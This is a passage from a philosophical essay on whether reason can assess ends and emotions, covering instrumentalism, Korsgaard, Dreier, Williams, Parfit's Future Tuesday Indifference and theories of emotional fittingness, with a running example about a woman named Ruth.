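René Descartes gave the passions a useful role in thought and action, though people often blame him for separating reason from feeling because he held that mind and body are different substances. In *The Passions of the Soul* (1649), he argued that the passions make people want things that are useful to them and strengthen thoughts that might otherwise fade. Fear makes a man want to run, and wonder makes him attend to something new and remember it. Descartes warned that passions exaggerate how good or bad things are, and that people need experience and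 reason to correct them. He still concluded that all the passions are good by nature, and that people need only avoid misusing them or having them to excess. His view comes close to the causal claim.

Baruch Spinoza went further in his *Ethics* (1677). He held, as Hume later did, that only an emotion can restrain another emotion, and that a true belief about what is good cannot do so merely by being true. But he also thought that knowledge of good and evil can itself be an emotion, and that some desires arise from reason and can never be excessive. He could therefore see the mind as a contest of forces, as Hume did, and still count reason among them.

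Spinoza is also hard to fit into MacIntyre's history. He denied that nature has any purposes, and thought people believed in them mainly out of ignorance. Yet he argued that we can use reason to work out what is most worth wanting, which he took to be understanding. MacIntyre could reply that Spinoza had no right to that conclusion once he had given up natural purposes. Even if that is so, one of the strongest opponents of natural purpose still thought people could use reason to decide which ends to pursue.

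In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith treated feelings as things people can get right or wrong. He thought a feeling was in proportion to its cause if an impartial spectator could share it. By this test, as by Aristotle's, Ruth could be too angry about a forgotten visit.

Twenty years after Hume described the man who prefers the destruction of the world to a scratched finger, Smith gave his own example. A humane European who expected to lose his little finger tomorrow would lie awake tonight, though he would sleep soundly after hearing that an earthquake had swallowed China. Yet he would be horrified at the thought of sacrificing all those people to save his finger. Smith says benevolence is too weak to explain this, and credits "reason, principle, conscience", his names for the spectator within. But he thought that people's first perceptions of right and wrong come from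 feeling, not reason, and that reason draws general rules from them.

Critics accuse Immanuel Kant more often than any other philosopher of excluding feeling from morality. He distrusted most inclinations, and thought a rational being would wish to be free of them. But he made an exception for respect, which he described in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) as a feeling that reason itself produces. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788) he explained how. When a man recognises what morality requires of him, his self-conceit is humbled, which is painful, but he also comes to esteem the moral law. Kant says that he feels this respect before a humble, ordinary person more upright than himself, and that his mind bows whether he wants it to or not.

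These philosophers did not all hold Aristotle's view. Descartes thought passions useful to a mind that could reason without them, and Kant approved of one feeling while distrusting most others. But between 1649 and 1788, philosophers disagreed about whether reason had anything to do with feeling, so Hobbes and Hume did not represent the views of their age as a whole.

### Who holds the narrow view, and since when?

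Instrumentalism became common among philosophers much later than the story suggests. In *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, Sylvan writes that it "was once common" to treat practical rationality as wholly instrumental. His examples date from 1987 and 1996, and he cites remarks the American philosopher Robert Nozick made in 1993 to show how dominant the view seemed then. He adds that attributing the view to Hume may be a mistake. His evidence is a footnote with three examples rather than a survey, but he is a specialist with no wish to defend the view.

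According to Sylvan, philosophers who write about the requirements of rationality now more often think that only some of them are instrumental. One non-instrumental requirement is that people should intend to do what they believe they ought to do. A poisoner who believes that he ought to kill his neighbours, and intends to, meets this requirement, so accepting it is at most a partial return to Aristotle. Many philosophers have given up instrumentalism but still treat rationality as a kind of consistency.

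Sylvan himself wants to drop instrumental rationality altogether. He argues that when someone knocks before entering a friend's room, knocking is itself respecting her friend's privacy, and she need not be using it as a means of bringing that respect about. His title alludes to Horkheimer's, but he thinks the Frankfurt School left its work unfinished because it criticized instrumental reasoning under capitalism but not the instrumental reasoning of Robinson Crusoe.

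Economists have changed less. Elster points out that their standard model does not require rational people to be selfish, though critics often assume that it does. But it still includes no test of whether people's desires are good. Psychologists and behavioural economists have shown at length that people fall short of the model, but one can accept their findings and still keep it as the standard of rationality. A few economists have questioned that standard. Amartya Sen imagines someone who sees a man cutting off his toes with a blunt knife and advises him to use a sharper one. Sen thinks that rationality requires people to examine their objectives as well as their methods. The AI researchers who adopted the economists' standard left the choice of goals to the designer.

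So Horkheimer's description of subjective reason fits the official theory of economics and of much computer science since the mid-twentieth century. It also fits many English-speaking philosophers for a few decades near the end of that century, but fewer now. It does not fit the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, when the narrow view had distinguished defenders and opponents. Weber may well be right about bureaucracies, but evidence for that would have to come from the history of offices and courts.

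There is less reason to believe the story about people in general. Horkheimer begins his book by reporting that the average man, when pressed, will say that reasonable things are useful, but he gives no evidence that people actually say this. The same man would probably tell Ruth that it was unreasonable to stay angry with her brother after she learned about the train, and he would not mean that her anger was inefficient.

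## Can reason choose ends, or only means?

The case for instrumentalism is simple, and it doesn't depend on the view being as old or as popular as the usual histories suggest. Ruth's friend thinks the house deserves more than 15 points. If Ruth asks why, the friend can say that Ruth's mother has been happy there for fifty years. If Ruth asks why that should matter to her, the friend can say that Ruth loves her mother. But if Ruth didn't love her, the friend would have to find something else Ruth cares about, and if she couldn't, she would have nothing left to say. Millgram (1991) wrote his dissertation, *Instrumental and Non-Instrumental Practical Reasoning*, to attack instrumentalism, but he admits that this line of thought makes it a natural position to reach.

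### What an instrumentalist can say

Fehige (2001) points out in *Instrumentalism* that the merits of instrumentalism depend on what an end is. He starts from the idea that some things are dear to people, and that acting rationally means looking after those things as well as one can. Roughly, something is dear to a person if picturing it fully and vividly would please her. A plumber mending a tap may not be thinking about his children, but their happiness is still dear to him because the thought of it would please him. Fehige suggests refinements for odd cases. For example, the person should be sober, awake and calm, and it should not count if she is pleased only because the thing will get her something else.

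On this account, people can be wrong about their own ends. Ruth's brother says he wants his share of the house money for a boat. If he pictured owning the boat, including the mornings spent scraping its hull, and felt nothing, the boat would not be dear to him, and Ruth could fairly tell him so. Fehige also makes feeling essential to having ends, since he takes desires to be pleasant or unpleasant thoughts. So tying practical reason to feeling does not by itself refute instrumentalism, because people might need feelings to have any ends and those ends might still be beyond rational criticism.

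*Practical Rationality and the Limits of Instrumentalism* (1996), a dissertation defending the view, adds that some arguments that seem to be about ultimate ends are really about what leads to them or what they consist in. If Ruth and her friend argue about how much the house matters, they may disagree only about how miserable her mother would be in the care home.

Instrumentalism also seems to require fewer assumptions than its rivals. Criticising an end in itself apparently requires values that hold whatever anybody wants, and many philosophers doubt that a scientific picture of the world has room for them. But instrumentalism has its own rule, that people should take the means to their ends, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on practical reason points out that this rule is also meant to hold whether or not people want to follow it. Instrumentalists who reject other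 such rules would need to explain why they accept this one.

### Achilles and the Tortoise

The American philosopher James Dreier proposed an answer in "Humean Doubts about the Practical Justification of Morality" (1997). He based it on "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles", a short dialogue that Lewis Carroll, the author of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, published in 1895. Achilles and the Tortoise discuss three statements:

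- A: Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- Z: The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z. Achilles asks him to accept C, the statement that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C but still not Z, so Achilles offers him D, the statement that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts D too, and they can go on like this for ever. Achilles has treated a rule for drawing conclusions as one more thing to believe. A and B were already enough to prove Z, and another premise is no use to someone who does not move from premises to conclusions.

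Dreier thinks that desires work in a similar way. Suppose Colin wants to catch the 8.15 train and believes that he will catch it only if he leaves now, but still isn't moved to leave. Giving him a further desire, to take the means to his ends, wouldn't help. He would then have two desires that leaving now would satisfy, but his trouble is that he does not go from wanting something to doing what would achieve it. He wouldn't do so with the new desire, or with any further desire we added.

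A desire can give someone a reason to follow other rules. A man who sees no point in wearing a tie to a funeral may see one when he remembers that he does not want to upset the widow. If he doesn't mind upsetting her, he can ignore the rule about ties and still have reasons to do other things. But no desire could lead Colin to follow the means-end rule unless he already followed it, and without it he could not act on any of his desires. Dreier concludes that this rule has a special status. An instrumentalist can then accept it as binding on everyone, whatever they want, and still ask for a justification of every other rule.

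Brunero (2005) denies that the regress supports instrumentalism. On his view, being instrumentally rational involves a commitment to combine willing an end with taking the means. This commitment therefore cannot be one of the things combined, just as Achilles's rule could not be one of the premises.

Other requirements may be of the same kind. Suppose Ruth believes that she ought to visit her mother on Sunday, but her beliefs about what she ought to do never affect what she intends. A friend might persuade her that people ought to do what they believe they ought to do, but this would only give her one more belief that doesn't affect her intentions. So nobody can argue her into following this requirement either. Dreier could reply that Ruth might still act on her desires, whereas Colin can't act on anything. That difference makes the means-end rule more basic, but it doesn't show that practical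 reason contains nothing else.

### Can anyone break the rule?

In the *Groundwork*, Kant stated the means-end rule that whoever wills an end also wills the necessary means within his power, so far as reason decisively influences what he does. He called instructions that depend on an end *hypothetical imperatives*, such as "Exercise, if you want to be fit." A *categorical imperative* would apply to people whatever their ends were. Most philosophers have found hypothetical imperatives easy to accept and have argued only about categorical ones.

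Korsgaard (1997), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, asks why hypothetical imperatives, which require us to take the means to our ends, should bind anyone. This requirement can't guide a person if her end is whatever she is most moved to pursue, as a follower of Hume might say, because she then meets it whatever she does. Suppose Ruth decides on Saturday to visit her mother on Sunday, but when Sunday comes she stays in bed. On this view, her end on Sunday was to stay in bed, and she took the means to it. If she had gone, visiting would have been her end, and she would have taken the means to that.

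*The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality* (Hubin, 2001) opens with the king from *The Little Prince*, who wants above all for people to obey him, so he commands them to do what they are going to do anyway. He forbids the prince to yawn, but when the prince says he can't help it, the king orders him to yawn.

Ruth broke the rule only if the visit was still her end while she lay in bed pursuing something else. Korsgaard thinks this is possible only if the visit had some authority over her. When Ruth decided to go, she had to regard her decision as giving her a reason that would still hold on Sunday, however warm the bed was. Korsgaard traces this authority to autonomy, a person's capacity to govern herself by her own principles, rather than to values that exist apart from anyone's will. She concludes that people are required to take the means to their ends only if there are also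 ends they are required to have. If she is right, an instrumentalist who accepts only the requirement about means has an incoherent position.

Korsgaard's argument succeeds against anyone who defines a person's end as whatever that person pursues, but instrumentalists can define it differently. By Fehige's test, the visit could matter more to Ruth than another hour in bed, even while she stays in bed. Korsgaard can ask why the end that matters more should have authority over the stronger impulse, and Dreier would say that nobody could answer that question without already accepting the means-end rule.

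A person can also treat an end as having authority without being required to have that end. The poisoner can decide on Saturday to kill his neighbours on Sunday and hold himself to the decision when he would rather stay in bed, though nothing requires him to have this end. Korsgaard needs the rest of Kant's moral theory to rule his end out.

Finlay, in *Against All Reason?*, offers instrumentalists a different reply. He argues that a genuine means-end norm would have to be one that people could break and that we could reasonably expect them to follow. He considers several versions, including Korsgaard's, and finds none that meets both conditions. If there is no such norm, instrumentalists have made no exception for it, and their opponents can't use it to argue for others. But an instrumentalist who gives this reply can no longer say that the smoker who knowingly buys cigarettes has broken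 a requirement of reason.

### Practical nihilism

Millgram (2023), in *Practical Nihilism*, observes that Korsgaard's argument puts instrumentalists under pressure from both nihilists, who think that nobody has reasons to do anything, and philosophers such as Kant, who think that some ends are required. Korsgaard argues that any reason for accepting the means-end rule is matched by a reason for accepting required ends, and any doubt about required ends by a doubt about the means-end rule. So instrumentalists have to either give up their rule or accept required ends as well. Korsgaard thinks they should accept required ends, because she takes it as settled that people who have to decide what to do can't be nihilists.

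Millgram disagrees with her and, he admits, with his younger self. He argues that people are so bad at working out what to do that they do not really know what doing it well would look like. For centuries doctors gave treatments that did not work, and he suspects they did not care enough to find out. More recently, surgeons injected medical cement into fractured bones to relieve pain. Two careful studies found it no better than a placebo, but spine surgeons at a professional conference insisted it had helped patient after patient. Doctors at least learned to count successes and failures, but in most of life hardly anyone does. Millgram makes an exception for simple actions such as lifting a cup to drink, because evolution has had millions of years to refine them.

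This is good evidence that people overrate their means-end reasoning, but it doesn't do much to support nihilism. The surgeons were wrong because they wanted to relieve pain and the cement relieved it no better than a placebo, so calling the treatment a failure assumes that they should have used something effective. And since doctors improved once they began to count, people do have some idea of what good means-end reasoning looks like. Still, Millgram is right that Korsgaard needs an argument against nihilism, because having to make decisions does not guarantee that there are good reasons for making them one way rather than another.

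### Does having an end give anyone a reason?

Suppose the poisoner needs arsenic to carry out his plan. If having an end always gave people a reason to take the means, he would have a reason to buy some, and anyone could create reasons just by adopting new ends. *Hypothetical Imperatives* (2010) compares a theory that has rules about means but no worthwhile ends to an irrigation system with no water in it. The rules can only pass on to the means whatever value the end already has.

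Something seems wrong with a poisoner who intends to kill, knows that he must buy arsenic today to do it, and refuses to buy any. Broome and others have suggested that reason requires him to buy the arsenic or give up the plan, without favouring either. On this view, he can be incoherent even though he has no reason to buy arsenic. Instrumentalists can accept this requirement, but it only governs which attitudes go together, so they would need something more to tell anyone what to do.

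Joseph Raz (2005), a philosopher of law and ethics, argues in *Instrumental Rationality: A Reprise* that no separate rule requires people to take the means to their ends. When people have a good enough reason to do something, they have a reason to follow any one of the plans that would help them do it. That reason comes from whatever makes the thing worth doing, and having it as an end adds nothing. In his view, people who irrationally neglect the means to their ends are failing to respond properly to reasons as they see them, and they can fail in the same way when their ends are not in question.

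Raz also thinks that such failures are rarer than others suppose. Someone may intend to retire to the seaside in twenty years and have no plans for getting there, and there is nothing wrong with that. A smoker who believes that he can quit only by stopping all at once may still be working up the courage to do it, and Raz says that he is not yet irrational.

Broome objects that, on Raz's principle, there are reasons everywhere. If you have a reason not to be hungry this afternoon, the principle implies that you have some reason to kill yourself, since that would prevent hunger just as eating the lunch in front of you would. Raz accepts this. He argues that strong reasons against an action do not show that there is no reason for it, and that people may deny there is one only because mentioning a reason suggests that it is weighty. A more serious difficulty is that a poisoner who uses arsenic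 seems to reason better than one who uses chalk, though by Raz's account neither has any reason to poison people. Raz could say that the poisoner who uses arsenic responds better to the reasons he thinks he has.

Sylvan would call it instrumental reasoning if someone pursued disarmament because she thought it would help bring about peace, but not if she knocked before entering a friend's room. He thinks philosophers often miss this difference, which also applies to what people value. A man may treasure a scarf he seldom wears because a friend gave it to him. He values the scarf because he values the friendship, not as a means of producing friendship.

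### Radios and Tuesdays

In "Putting Rationality in Its Place" (1993), the American philosopher Warren Quinn imagines being disposed to turn on any radio that he sees is off. He does not want to hear music or the news, silence does not bother him, and he sees nothing good about having a radio on. If wanting something is just being disposed to get it, he wants radios to be on. But Quinn denies that this disposition gives him even a weak reason to turn one on. He concludes that a disposition alone cannot make an action reasonable, and that a person also has to see something good in what he is after.

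Fehige's account of ends gives instrumentalists an answer to Quinn's radio man. The thought of a radio playing does not please him, so turning it on is not one of his ends. If he beamed with pleasure whenever he pictured one playing, he would resemble a collector of beer mats, and few people think collectors are irrational. Quinn's supporters could say that he would then have a reason to turn radios on, because enjoyment is worth having. The case is therefore a good objection to instrumentalists who think of desires as mere tendencies to act, but not to those who think of desires as feelings.

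Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, described a harder case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man cares about his future pains and pleasures as other people do, except for those that will come on a Tuesday. On Monday he would choose agony on Tuesday over a much milder pain on Wednesday. He knows that the agony will be his and will hurt as much as it would on any other day. When Tuesday comes, he minds it as anyone would. Parfit thought this preference was irrational because the day of the week has nothing to do with how bad a pain is. Hume could call the man who would let the world be destroyed cruel, but he could not say the same of this man, who harms only himself.

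An instrumentalist who counts only present desires has no grounds to criticise a man who, on Monday, willingly chooses pain for Tuesday. They can criticise him if they also count his future desires, because on Tuesday he will desperately want the pain to stop. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on practical reason, if reason requires people to consider desires they do not yet have, it is hard to explain why it should not also require them to consider other people's desires.

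The American philosopher Sharon Street thinks that what people have reason to do depends on what follows from their own values. In "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009), she replies that Parfit's description leaves out too much to support his verdict. She fills in the story so that the man is fully coherent and understands everything his indifference involves. He then seems very strange, but Street thinks he isn't making a mistake.

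It is hard to say what such a man would be like. If he spends every Tuesday wishing he had chosen differently on Monday, his preferences on the two days conflict. If he does not mind the pain even on Tuesday, it is doubtful that he is in agony, and his choice on Monday is not so odd. Perhaps he hates the pain on Tuesday but still thinks he chose correctly. Parfit would say that this man is ignoring an excellent reason to avoid agony. Those who agree with Street would say that agony gives people reasons because they care about it, and that nobody can show this man is wrong to have stopped caring.

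*Practical Rationality and the Limits of Instrumentalism* argues that examples of irrational desires merely appeal to intuitions that many people will not share. That describes this dispute fairly, but instrumentalists also rely on intuition when they call the smoker irrational.

### What would count as a good retirement?

Even if Parfit is right, his example does not show how anyone could reason their way to a better end. Millgram thought instrumentalism had succeeded mainly because philosophers had not described the alternatives clearly.

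Aurel Kolnai and David Wiggins each tried to describe how people reason about ends. Kolnai, a Hungarian-born philosopher, argued in "Deliberation Is of Ends" (1962) that finding means is a matter of working out facts, and that people really deliberate about their ends. Wiggins, a British philosopher, argued in "Deliberation and Practical Reason" (1975) that scholars had misunderstood Aristotle's remark that people deliberate about means, because the Greek phrase covers whatever contributes to an end, including the things it consists in. Wiggins pointed out that people often start with a vague end, such as an interesting holiday or a good life, and that their difficulty is working out what would count as one.

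Suppose Ruth will stop work in three years and wants a good retirement. At first she imagines a cottage by the sea and no alarm clock. She rents one for a fortnight in November, enjoys four days of it, and is bored by the second week. She decides that a good retirement takes more than rest. Her retired uncle played golf every day and was miserable, while a retired colleague who mends bicycles for the local school seems happier than he ever was in the office. Ruth wonders whether she wants to be useful. But she has been useful to an employer for forty years and is tired of it, so she tries a narrower description of what she wants, which is to be useful to people she has chosen and free to say no.

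She tests this by helping at an evening class for adults learning to read. She likes it more than she expected, but three evenings a week exhaust her and leave too little time for her mother. She decides that a good retirement would be teaching two days a week, living near her mother, and spending a fortnight by the sea in June.

Ruth wanted teaching to be part of a good retirement, not a cause of one. In a smaller example from Sylvan, someone wants to eat something light and vegetarian, sees that the only such dish on the menu is a salad, and thinks it would be very nice. She doesn't eat the salad as a means to eating something light. Some philosophers use "means" more broadly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on instrumental rationality says that playing one measure can count as a means to playing a sonata. In that sense Ruth was choosing means, but her original wish did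 not determine which ones to choose, and she could have chosen badly.

Someone has to specify an end before anyone can calculate the means to it. Millgram observes in *Practical Nihilism* that people cannot measure education because they don't really understand what it is. The consultant had figures for "a year without a serious fall", but that was already one interpretation of what it would mean for Ruth's mother to be all right, and perhaps a poor one.

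Ruth's feelings gave her evidence that reading might not have, because she could have read about the cottage for a year without discovering that she would be bored there. Millgram argues in his dissertation that people can find out what is worth wanting for its own sake by attending to pleasure. He also argues that learning what one's desires are for can show that they conflict, as Ruth's wishes for solitude and company did. He adds that love and friendship can give people reason to change their ends. If Ruth became fond of a roofer in her class, she might come to care whether he could read to his grandchildren, and rearrange her week to help him.

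An instrumentalist may say that Ruth wanted to be useful all along and only found out in November. This could be true, and Fehige's test would explain how she could have wanted it without knowing. The reply is less convincing about the roofer, whom she had never met, because the instrumentalist would have to say that she already wanted to help anyone she might become fond of. That is much like Hume's appeal to a general appetite for good. Instrumentalists can always describe an earlier desire vague enough to cover the later one, but the vaguer it is, the less it explains why she ended up with one way of life and not another.

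### Williams on existing motives

Bernard Williams, another British philosopher, accepted most of this but still thought that reasons depend on motives people already have. In "Internal and External Reasons" (1979), he argued that a person has a reason to do something only if she could come to be motivated to do it by deliberating soundly from her existing motives. He counted loyalties, projects, habits of evaluation and patterns of emotional response among these motives, as well as desires in the narrow sense. In Williams's example, someone who wants a gin and tonic has no reason to drink one made with petrol instead of gin, because he would not want to if he knew what was in the bottle.

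Williams thought deliberation included not only finding means but also fitting projects together, deciding which of two conflicting aims matters more, and working out what would make an entertaining evening. He also included imagination, which can create desires and remove them. Ruth's brother wants to sell the house quickly and is thinking of the money. If he pictured the removal men carrying out the table where he used to do his homework, while his mother waited in the car, he might no longer want a quick sale. He might even want something that had never occurred to him, such as moving in for the winter. Because nobody can predict which desires imagination will create or remove, Williams accepted that what a person has reason to do is sometimes indefinite.

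But the brother might picture all this and feel nothing. Williams thought the brother has no reason to wait if no sound deliberation from his motives would lead him to do so. Ruth can call him selfish and hard, but she would be wrong to say he is overlooking a reason. Williams's own example was Owen Wingrave, from a story by Henry James. Owen's family tell him he has a reason to join the army because his ancestors were soldiers. He hates everything about military life, and Williams thought the family's claim is false if none of Owen's other motives would lead him to join.

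Philosophers who disagree with Williams often compare desires with beliefs. Someone who sees wet streets can come to believe that it has rained without having wanted to believe it. If evidence can produce a new belief in this way, perhaps seeing a reason can produce a new motive. The brother might realise that his mother would be frightened, and that alone might make him start to care. In "Skepticism about Practical Reason" (1986), Korsgaard agreed with Williams that a reason must be able to move a rational person. But she argued that this requirement doesn't limit what reasons there are until we know what can move a rational person, and that Williams had not shown that only existing motives can.

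### How much can an instrumentalist accept?

Instrumentalists can adopt nearly everything Williams includes in deliberation. They can ask people to correct false beliefs, calm down, imagine the results and spell out vague ends. They can even agree with Ruth's friend that 15 is too low. If Ruth thought calmly about her mother in the kitchen and then in the care home's lounge, she might raise the figure to 25.

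The friend's other supporters would recommend the same thinking and welcome the same result, but for a different reason. They hold that the house matters because of what it means to Ruth's mother, and that Ruth is more likely to see how much it matters when she thinks calmly. An instrumentalist holds that 25 is the better figure because it agrees with what Ruth cares about on reflection. If she had thought just as carefully and settled on 5, an instrumentalist would have to say that 5 was right for her.

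The two sides therefore disagree only about people whose ends survive every such correction. The poisoner might know all the facts, calmly picture his neighbours' deaths and their children's grief, and still be delighted. An instrumentalist would have to say that he is reasoning correctly. (Some writers on AI defend a related claim about machines, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any goal.) Instrumentalists could exclude the poisoner's desire because it is vile, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on practical reason observes that anyone who excludes desires on such grounds has abandoned Hume's framework.

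Opponents of instrumentalism can say that the poisoner is making a mistake, but they have to explain what kind of mistake it is. He isn't wrong about what arsenic does, what his neighbours will suffer or what he enjoys. If he is wrong about anything, it is about whether their deaths are worth delighting in.

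## Can emotions and desires be rational or irrational?

The poisoner's delight is about something, his neighbours' deaths, and it presents them as good. If they aren't good, his delight gets them wrong. Defenders of the assessment claim, that emotions and desires can themselves be rational or irrational, can generalise from cases like this:

1. An emotion is about something.
2. It presents that thing as having some value, such as being dangerous, shameful or splendid.
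3. The thing may lack that value, so the emotion can fit or fail to fit.
4. People can have evidence about whether the thing has that value, so an emotion can be well or badly supported.
5. A state that can be right or wrong about its object, and well or badly supported, can be reasonable or unreasonable in much the way a belief can.

Hume rejected the second step because he thought passions represent nothing. Most recent philosophers of emotion accept some version of that step. They disagree about how an emotion presents its object, and some of their answers make the fifth step harder to accept.

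### Four questions about one fear

Suppose Ruth is walking with her four-year-old niece when a growling dog comes out of a gateway, and Ruth is afraid. We can judge her fear by four standards.

| Standard | Question | A reason not to be afraid |
|---|---|---|
| Fit | Is the dog dangerous? | It is a pug, too small to do much harm. |
| Evidential support | Does what Ruth knows suggest that it is dangerous? | A neighbour has told her that it growls at everyone and bites no one. |
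| Usefulness | Will being afraid help? | Dogs can smell fear. |
| Moral propriety | Is it good of her to be afraid? | Her niece needs an example of courage. |

The pug, the smell of fear and the good example come from a chapter by the American philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson in Hatzimoysis's *Philosophy and the Emotions* (2003).

The answers can differ. If the dog is huge and bares its teeth, but is on a chain that Ruth can't see, the evidence supports her fear, but the fear doesn't fit because the dog can't reach her. If the dog looks half asleep but has rabies, and Ruth is afraid only because she fears all dogs, her fear fits by luck. Even a fitting and well-supported fear may be useless if it makes her freeze when she ought to pick up the child. Some philosophers also count strength as part of fit, so terror of a dog that might nip her ankle wouldn't fit because it would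 be out of proportion to the danger.

D'Arms and Jacobson observe that someone afraid of a dog is quite likely to calm down if she learns that it is a pug, but not if she reflects that she ought to set an example, at least in the short term. This is some evidence for the assessment claim, because if fear were like a headache, learning the dog's breed would have no special effect on it.

In "The Moralistic Fallacy" (2000), D'Arms and Jacobson warned against confusing fit with moral propriety, a warning that Yao describes as canonical. Suppose Ruth's friend gets the promotion they both wanted. It may be mean of Ruth to envy her, but it doesn't follow that the envy is inaccurate, because the friend does have something good that Ruth lacks. The warning applies to the poisoner too. Nearly everyone will agree that his delight in his neighbours' deaths is wicked, but someone who says that it is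 also mistaken needs a further reason, one that shows the deaths are bad.

People also confuse fit with usefulness. Amos Tversky and Dale Griffin described two jobs to a group of students, one paying $35,000 when equally qualified colleagues earned $38,000, and the other paying $33,000 when colleagues earned $30,000. They asked about half the students which job they would choose, and 84 per cent picked the first. They asked the rest which job would make them happier, and 62 per cent picked the second. Mun (2016), in *The Rationalities of Emotion*, argues that judgements based on feeling may have their own standard, and that even a bad judgement of this kind wouldn't show that the emotion behind it was irrational. An economist might call feelings about other people's pay irrational because they favour the job that pays $2,000 less. But resentment at earning less than one's colleagues fits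 if the difference is unfair, and the extra $2,000 has no bearing on that. The study also doesn't show that any student was inconsistent, because different students answered the two questions.

### Are emotions judgements?

The fifth step is easiest if emotions are judgements. The American philosopher Robert Solomon first defended that view in print in 1973, and Martha Nussbaum stated it most fully in *Upheavals of Thought* (2001), where she describes her grief at her mother's death. She argues that to grieve was to accept that someone enormously important in her life was gone for good, and that the pain was part of accepting this rather than something that followed it. She takes the theory from the Stoics but rejects their view that such judgements are false.

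A man can be afraid of flying while believing that it is safe and knowing that driving to the airport is riskier. This is an obvious difficulty for the view that emotions are judgements. D'Arms and Jacobson point out that such people don't worry when their friends fly, and don't buy insurance when they have to fly themselves. If the man's fear is the judgement that flying is dangerous, he holds two contradictory judgements, and the main evidence that he judges flying to be dangerous is his fear.

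Nussbaum accepts that people like him have contradictory beliefs, which is certainly possible. Solomon says the judgements he has in mind need not be conscious or put into words, and he calls them "hasty and dogmatic". But if the man can hold a judgement that he would never assert, draws no conclusions from and can't get rid of, the word "judgement" has lost much of its usual meaning.

Other philosophers weaken the theory and say that the man thinks of flying as dangerous without believing that it is. D'Arms and Jacobson test this proposal on pride. According to the British philosopher Philippa Foot, a person can be proud only of something he believes is splendid and in some way his own. Yet a football fan is proud when his team wins, though he knows that he didn't play. On the weaker theory, he merely thinks of the victory as his. D'Arms and Jacobson argue that he thinks of it as his only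 in the sense that he is proud of it, so the thought can't explain his pride.

They conclude that Foot was describing when pride is fitting, not what pride contains. The fan and a critic can then argue about whether a goal someone else scored is something the fan can fittingly be proud of. Likewise, fear is fitting when there is danger, but a baby or a rabbit can be afraid without having the concept of danger. This seems right, and it means that the claim that emotions can be assessed as rational or irrational doesn't depend on the judgement theory of emotion.

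It also helps D'Arms and Jacobson explain why some emotions persist despite beliefs that ought to end them. They think that fear, anger and a dozen or so other emotions come from special mechanisms that evolved to deal with recurring problems, such as predators and rivals, and that work partly independently of conscious judgement. Anger that consists partly in a particular belief doesn't persist in this way once the belief is gone. For example, an academic who is furious at being refused a permanent post stops being furious about the refusal when she learns that she got the job.

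### Are they perceptions of value?

In one visual illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because one has arrowheads pointing outwards and the other inwards. They still look unequal to someone who has just measured them. The nervous flyer's fear also persists despite what the flyer knows, and this similarity is one attraction of the view that emotions are like perceptions. According to Tappolet (2016), in *Emotion and Perception*, emotions present the world as being a certain way, as sight and hearing do, and don't require concepts. They also have a distinctive feel, and nobody can start or stop them at will.

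Ronald de Sousa compared emotions with perception in *The Rationality of Emotion* (1987). He thought children learn what each emotion is about from typical early scenes, such as losing a parent's attention to someone else. Patricia Greenspan, in her chapter of the book Hatzimoysis edited, doubts that such scenes can show when an emotion is appropriate. She imagines a man who feels jealous at a party because his wife exchanges glances with another man. His wife and the other man are colleagues reacting to a third person's professional blunder. An early scene might explain why the glance upset him, but to say that his jealousy is misplaced, we have to ask what it implies about his wife and whether that is true.

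A different objection is that people give reasons for emotions but not for perceptions. If someone asks Ruth why a tomato looks red to her, she might explain it by mentioning the light, but she can't justify its looking red. If her brother asks why she is afraid of their mother's stairs, she can say that the carpet is loose. If she could find nothing wrong with the stairs, he might call her fear unreasonable, whereas nobody is unreasonable for seeing two equal lines as unequal in an optical illusion.

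Tappolet answers the irrationality charge by pointing out that our emotional systems are plastic. A nervous flyer can retrain his fear by taking a course, so it makes sense to expect more of him than of people looking at the lines. That explains why criticising his fear may do some good, but it doesn't quite explain why we call the fear irrational. A singer can also train a poor ear for pitch, but nobody thinks her irrational for having one.

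A perceptual theorist can say that the loose carpet is a reason to think the stairs are dangerous, and that Ruth notices the danger by feeling afraid. But Ruth can fear the stairs only because she has seen the carpet or heard about it. Her fear depends on her other mental states, and if one of them is an unreasonable belief, the fear seems unreasonable as a result. Seeing the carpet doesn't depend on earlier information in this way, so in this respect an emotion is more like a conclusion than a perception.

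### Are they attitudes?

The philosophers Julien Deonna and Fabrice Teroni begin from this dependence in *The Emotions* (2012). On their view, sight, memory or belief supplies the object, and the emotion is an attitude towards that object. Ruth can believe that it will rain, doubt it or merely suppose it. If she believes it, she treats it as true, though the content of her belief is only that it will rain. Similarly, if she fears a dog, she treats it as dangerous, though danger need not be part of what she perceives or thinks about. Deonna and Teroni identify emotional attitudes with felt bodily readiness. In fear, a person feels their body's readiness to avoid or lessen a harm, and in anger its readiness to hit back.

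They then have to explain why readiness to run, which isn't true or false, is correct when the dog is dangerous but not when Ruth would merely benefit from the exercise. Deonna and Teroni again appeal to belief. A belief is correct when it is true because of the kind of attitude belief is, and they say fear is correct when its object is dangerous for the same sort of reason. A critic can reply that we understand this for belief because believing something involves taking it to be so. If feeling ready to run involves taking the dog to be dangerous, the feeling represents the dog as dangerous after all, and the theory is close to Tappolet's.

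Pál-Wallin, in *Affective Engagement*, builds on the attitude theory but denies that emotions represent anything or that accuracy is what makes them fit. He thinks emotions express what a person cares about, and that whether an emotion fits depends on the person's whole outlook on what matters. This view is attractive for grief, since Ruth has no cause to mourn a stranger as she would mourn her mother. But it seems to imply that the poisoner's delight fits, as long as it agrees with everything else he cares about.

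### Huckleberry Finn

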